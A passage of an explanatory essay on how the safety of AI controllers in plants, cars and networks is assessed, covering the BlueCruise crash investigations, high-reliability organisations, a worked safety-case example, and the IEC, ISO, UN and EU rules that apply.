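Cameras that watch the driver can help only if they recognise inattention. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes in early 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. CNN (2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered, and that the monitoring systems missed glances away from the road.

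The NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. In one, the driver was looking at the car's display just before hitting a vehicle at 74 mph, according to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation*. The other driver was intoxicated and using a phone, so overreliance was only part of the explanation. Crash investigations are good evidence of how supervision fails, but they can't show how often it fails because they leave out the errors that drivers caught.

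### High-reliability organisations

Researchers who study dangerous workplaces offer a more constructive answer to rare errors. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that sufficiently complex systems will inevitably have catastrophic accidents. Partly in response, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids that had avoided such accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations.

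*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) applies research on high-reliability organisations to AI. These organisations are preoccupied with failure, and treat a long period without failures as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. Staff report near misses, investigate several possible explanations for each, and practise improvising responses to unexpected events. Anyone can stop operations, and decisions pass to whoever has the relevant expertise, even if they are junior.

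When failures are rare, supervisors can learn from near misses. If a plant has 100 near misses for every dangerous error, the operator who sees an error every five and a half years would see a near miss about every three weeks. At Uber, each encounter with a pedestrian away from a crosswalk was a chance to check how the software had classified that person, even when the car passed safely.

Dietterich wants AI systems to look for near misses themselves and to pass each problem to the person best able to handle it. He also argues against using AI where the people around it cannot do the same. When police in South Wales deployed face recognition 15 times, 2,451 of the 2,685 alarms were false. Staff at a public event might have time to check each alarm, but an officer wearing a body camera would not when confronting someone who may be armed.

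His most ambitious proposal is that AI should monitor the team for overconfidence and inattention and have the power to halt operations. This raises Bainbridge's question of who checks the alarm. The proposal also requires a safe way to stop, which a car on a motorway may not have.

Dietterich offers an argument without experimental evidence. In a later talk, which Werner describes in *Can AI be relied upon to run mission-critical systems*, he said that AI systems were still poor at detecting anomalies and unable to explain them. More recently, *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes the same principles for AI agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats a vote among several models as a form of deference to expertise, but models that share the same mistakes are a poor substitute for people with different knowledge. That paper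 warns that high reliability may make people rely on the system too much.

Even for human organisations, the evidence is less conclusive than it seems, because the researchers chose organisations with good records. Others may have had the same habits and still suffered accidents. Uber's reforms after Tempe do not settle the question either, because the company resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, where far fewer dangerous situations arise.

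In a fairer test, operators at similar plants would supervise the same AI, but only some of the plants would adopt near-miss reporting and regular practice. Researchers could then introduce rare faults in a simulator, where the faults would not damage trust in the real controller, and compare how many each group caught in time.

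## How standards and safety cases combine the evidence

No single test, proof or operating record can show that an AI controller is safe enough, so an assessor has to weigh all the evidence together and decide whether the controller may run. The assessor might work for a regulator, a certification company or the plant's owner. In many industries the developer presents the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after 167 people died in the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988.

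### A safety case step by step

A safety case has five parts:

- The claim states what is safe, where and for how long, with a number if possible.
- The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones and explains why they add up to it.
- The evidence supports each of the smaller claims.
- The assumptions are whatever the argument takes for granted.
- The voiding conditions are events after which the case no longer holds and operation must stop or change.

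Suppose a chemical plant wants an AI to control the level in a tank of flammable liquid. A safety monitor with a fallback controller can overrule the AI. If the level still rises too far, a separate float switch closes an emergency valve. The plant's engineers claim that the tank will overflow at most 10⁻⁷ times an hour, or about once in 1,100 years, as long as it holds the liquids named in the specification.

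They argue that the tank can overflow only if the AI drives the level too high, the monitor fails to stop it and the float switch fails as well. They set a limit for each, and multiplying the limits gives

10⁻³ per hour × 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per hour.

This is a tenth of the rate in the claim, and the difference has to cover whatever the calculation leaves out, such as a mistake during maintenance. Each limit then needs its own evidence:

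| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drives the level too high at most once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours of operation in which the monitor never had to step in | A new version of the AI, or a different liquid |
| The monitor and fallback controller miss at most one such event in 100 | A proof that the fallback can stop the flow in time, an analysis of worst-case timing, and 299 staged events without a miss | A slower valve, a new gauge or changed software |
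| The float switch and emergency valve fail at most once in 1,000 demands | Failure records for the same equipment, and yearly tests | A missed test |
| Nothing disables both the monitor and the float switch | Engineers' analysis of shared power, pipes and sensors | Any new shared part |

The AI's limit is 10,000 times looser than the tank's, and the plant could gather the evidence for it in about four months. During that time the AI has to run with all its protection in place, and an operator would normally watch it too.

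An assessor should check the last row most carefully, because no test supports it. The limits allow the monitor to miss an event only about once in 11 years, so the plant will never have enough misses to show whether the float switch tends to fail at the same time. If the liquid can form crystals that block the monitor's gauge and also jam the float, the switch might fail in one out of 100 misses. The overflow rate would then rise to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, making the claim false even though all three limits still hold. The assessor could refuse permission, ask for a different type of switch, or approve the AI only for liquids that do not crystallise.

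Doubts also add up: if the assessor is 95% confident in each of the three numerical limits, the confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85%. Assessors deal with this by asking for margins and attaching conditions, such as a lower maximum level for the first year.

Pan and colleagues propose a similar document for AI, which they call a reliability case. It lists the events that require new tests.

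### The general standard and its new edition

The current edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, dates from 2010. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineering blog from the chipmaker Analog Devices, summarises the standard's software part as advising against AI at any safety integrity level above SIL 1, the least strict, and taking no position at SIL 1. Developers may still use AI at the higher levels if they justify the choice. The entry concerns AI that corrects faults while a system is running, and the committee did not write it with neural networks that drive cars in mind.

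In 2022, KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* complained that the standard held no usable information on AI and that the committee had no plans to add any. KAN represents occupational safety interests in German standards work. The committee has since changed course, and the draft third edition sorts software into technology classes. The classes come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469:

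- Class I is AI that engineers can develop and check using existing safety standards.
- Class II is AI for which those standards are not enough, but for which engineers can name further methods that make up the difference.
- Class III is AI for which nobody can name a sufficient set of methods.

TR 5469 also grades how close the AI is to a safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
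| A1 | Part of a safety function, and able to make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety system but unable to make its decisions, as in diagnosing faults |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation that it cannot affect it |

The AI in the tank example is at level C, because its mistakes make the float switch act more often. A neural network inside the safety monitor would be at level A1 and would need far stronger evidence. This is a good reason to keep AI out of the monitor when something simpler would work.

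The technical report provides only information, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will also contain requirements. These will be in its first part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, with guidance and examples in two other parts. The draft of IEC 61508 that BSI, Britain's standards body, released for comment covers class I software on its own, but class II software only in combination with TS 22440. The draft's scope clause does not mention class III.

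Neither TS 22440 nor the new edition of IEC 61508 is finished. The comment period for the examples in TS 22440 closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. One part of the new IEC 61508 reached the final-draft stage in May, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists early 2027 as the expected date for the whole edition. Until then, developers who want to use a neural network in a safety function have to negotiate the method with the assessor. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues found in 2023 that no method for developing such systems was generally accepted.

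Work on AI in Europe's railway standards is even slower. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to EN 50716, the railway software standard, that would give examples of AI in areas not critical to safety.

### Guidance for plants and infrastructure

In December 2025, nine security agencies in seven countries, including CISA, the American agency for infrastructure security, gave plant owners more direct advice. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in equipment that controls physical processes. Its firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

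For other AI, the agencies advise owners to:

- limit the AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved
- test it away from the live plant before letting it near production
- set thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control
- add the AI's new ways of failing to existing safety procedures
- log its decisions under an identity that investigators can tell apart from other machines and users
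- require suppliers to report any sign that the AI can give bad advice

Most of this guidance would fit easily into a safety case, but it is voluntary and gives no failure rates. In its invented example, an AI that predicts generator breakdowns must cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, but its false alarms need only be "rare". An owner would have to replace that word with a number before an assessor could check the requirement.

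CISA also recommends human involvement, but warns that operators may lose their manual skills and that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The experiments on human supervisors support both warnings. A plant that follows CISA's advice still needs evidence that its operators can take over in time.

### Standards for cars and aircraft

The older standard for cars, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A driverless car can also be dangerous with nothing broken, for example if its camera works perfectly but the network has never learned to recognise a person in a wheelchair. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such weaknesses. It requires developers to make known dangerous situations acceptably safe, and to search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. The search has no natural end, so developers have to argue that it has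 gone far enough.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It treats training data as part of the design, so engineers have to specify what the data must contain and check that it does. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case covering the entire autonomous vehicle and the organisation that runs it. It also lists many hazards for the developer to consider and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no maximum crash rate.

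On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. Under UN Regulation No. 185, a national authority approves a type of vehicle, and other participating countries recognise the approval. The other version, a global technical regulation, binds makers only where a country writes it into its own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

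According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), makers must:

- run a safety management system that auditors check
- show that their simulators and other test environments are credible
- demonstrate that the car poses no unreasonable risk
- store safety-related data in the car
- monitor and report its performance after launch

The rules also require a safety case. In UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a leader of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This avoids a fixed set of tests that makers could train their software to pass, but it also gives approval authorities wide discretion. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the guidance on using that discretion was still in draft, with a revision due at a meeting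 in September 2026.

Reports differ on when the rules for self-driving cars take effect. UN News said about a month after adoption, but the working party's secretary told AFP to expect January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. January is more likely for Regulation No. 185, because its treaty gives countries six months to object.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in describing what evidence a trained model needs. In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the model will work, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and check the model again after installing it on the aircraft's computer. The guidance covers AI that assists a crew or works with one, and excludes models that keep learning in flight. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation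 on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

### European law and its timing

Companies have more reason to follow standards when a law refers to them or requires what they describe. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider of such a system must manage the risks, check the training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The Act sets no maximum failure rate, and it lets providers of critical infrastructure systems assess their own compliance without an outside body.

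These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay gives the standards committees time to finish, but until December 2027 a water company can install such a system without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements.

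Chemical plants are not on the Act's list of critical infrastructure, so the tank controller would not be in that category. The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, may cover some of the same equipment. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Whether this wording covers a network that stops learning before the maker sells it could be disputed. Like TR 5469, the regulation places its strictest requirements on AI that performs the safety function itself, so an AI that only runs the process would not need this assessment.

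### Communications networks

Communications networks have no widely used standard that, like IEC 61508, would set a limit on dangerous failures by an AI. Operators instead have legal duties about the service, such as keeping it available, connecting emergency calls and reporting serious outages. Under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, an operator must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72.

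These duties apply whether a person or an AI made the bad change. Australia's regulator is suing Optus over failed emergency calls and does not have to show who or what chose the wrong procedure. The duties give operators a strong reason to control their AI, but operators do not have to show that it is reliable before they switch it on.

The AI Act's category of critical digital infrastructure fills little of this gap because it covers only safety components, which the Act's preamble describes as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. An AI that detects fires in a data centre would count, but one that allocates radio capacity or updates firewalls probably would not, even though a firewall error can block emergency calls. CISA points to AI standards from ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, but those concern attacks on AI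 systems, and networks can also fail for other reasons.

### Absolute limits and comparison with people

Every safety case needs a criterion for "acceptably safe". IEC 61508 uses absolute limits, such as 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. The UN rules for cars instead require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

Engineers can divide an absolute limit among the parts of a system, as in the tank example, and can apply it where no record of human performance exists, as in most plants and networks. It also doesn't loosen if people start to drive worse. But a fixed limit can exclude a system that would save lives. At 25 miles an hour, the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour. A car twice as safe as the average driver would still exceed a limit of 10⁻⁷, and if it were banned, the more dangerous drivers it could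 have replaced would stay on the road.

Comparing the car with human drivers avoids that outcome and gives the public a standard they can understand. Its weakness is that someone has to choose which drivers to compare it with. The UN rules use careful drivers as the standard, but nobody has measured their crash rate separately. If careful drivers caused half as many deaths per mile as the average driver, a car maker would need 550 million miles without a death to show that its cars were as good, instead of the 275 million needed to match the average driver.

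Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, raised a related objection with NHTSA. It accepts the comparison as a general idea but considers it insufficient without objective criteria that makers and regulators can check. The public may also want more than equal safety. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 68% of American adults thought safety standards should be stricter for driverless cars than for ordinary ones, and 3% thought they should be less strict.

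An average also allows a good record in ordinary traffic to offset a serious fault elsewhere, such as the one Waymo's cars had around school buses. Regulators could avoid this by comparing total deaths and injuries with those caused by human drivers, and also setting an absolute limit for each situation that particularly worries them. For school buses, the limit might be one illegal pass in 1,000 encounters.

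### Confirmation bias and the choice of evidence

The main criticism of safety cases is that a developer who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to notice evidence that supports this and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson has argued that safety analysts should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

Critics' best-known example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's makers had completed the safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that they had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had left over 40% of the hazards unresolved. A competent analysis would probably have found the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

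Developers also choose which evidence to present. Suppose a system's failure rate is just above the limit, so it has a 5% chance of passing a test designed to give 95% confidence. If the developer runs five such tests, perhaps on five versions of a simulator, the chance of at least one pass is 23%. A safety case that includes only the successful test would look sound.

Defenders of safety cases reply that an independent assessor can find both kinds of problem. Consumer Reports warns that without one, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the maker alone decides whether its car is safe enough. This is a serious risk in the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly investigates vehicles already on the road. IEC says the new edition of IEC 61508 will add requirements for the independence of safety checks.

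An outside adviser also endorsed the Nimrod's safety case, so independent review did not save the aircraft. An assessor needs enough time and expertise to challenge the argument, and access to failed tests as well as successful ones. It also helps if the assessor chooses some of the tests after the developer has frozen the software. If the system handles 300 situations that the developer could not prepare for, the assessor can conclude that it fails in at most about 1% of situations of that kind.

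UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which keep testing the safety case after approval. Each is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold would show that part of the safety case is wrong. If the tank's AI were exactly at its limit, the monitor would step in about nine times a year, and 15 or more times only about one year in 30. Fifteen interventions in a year would therefore be a good reason to reopen the case. If the plant published the count, outsiders could check whether it had reopened the case when it should have. But a company that chooses its own indicators can leave out the revealing ones, so the assessor should make sure that every important claim has an indicator.

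Compulsory incident reports give companies less choice over what they disclose. NHTSA has required reports of certain crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. Consumer Reports wants companies to report the miles driven and to state whether the car was outside its operating envelope, whether a system failed and whether a remote assistant was involved. In 2026 NHTSA applied to renew the requirement for three years in a shorter form, to reduce the burden on companies and focus on critical information. A shorter form would still be enough for an assessor if it included the mileage and the software version.
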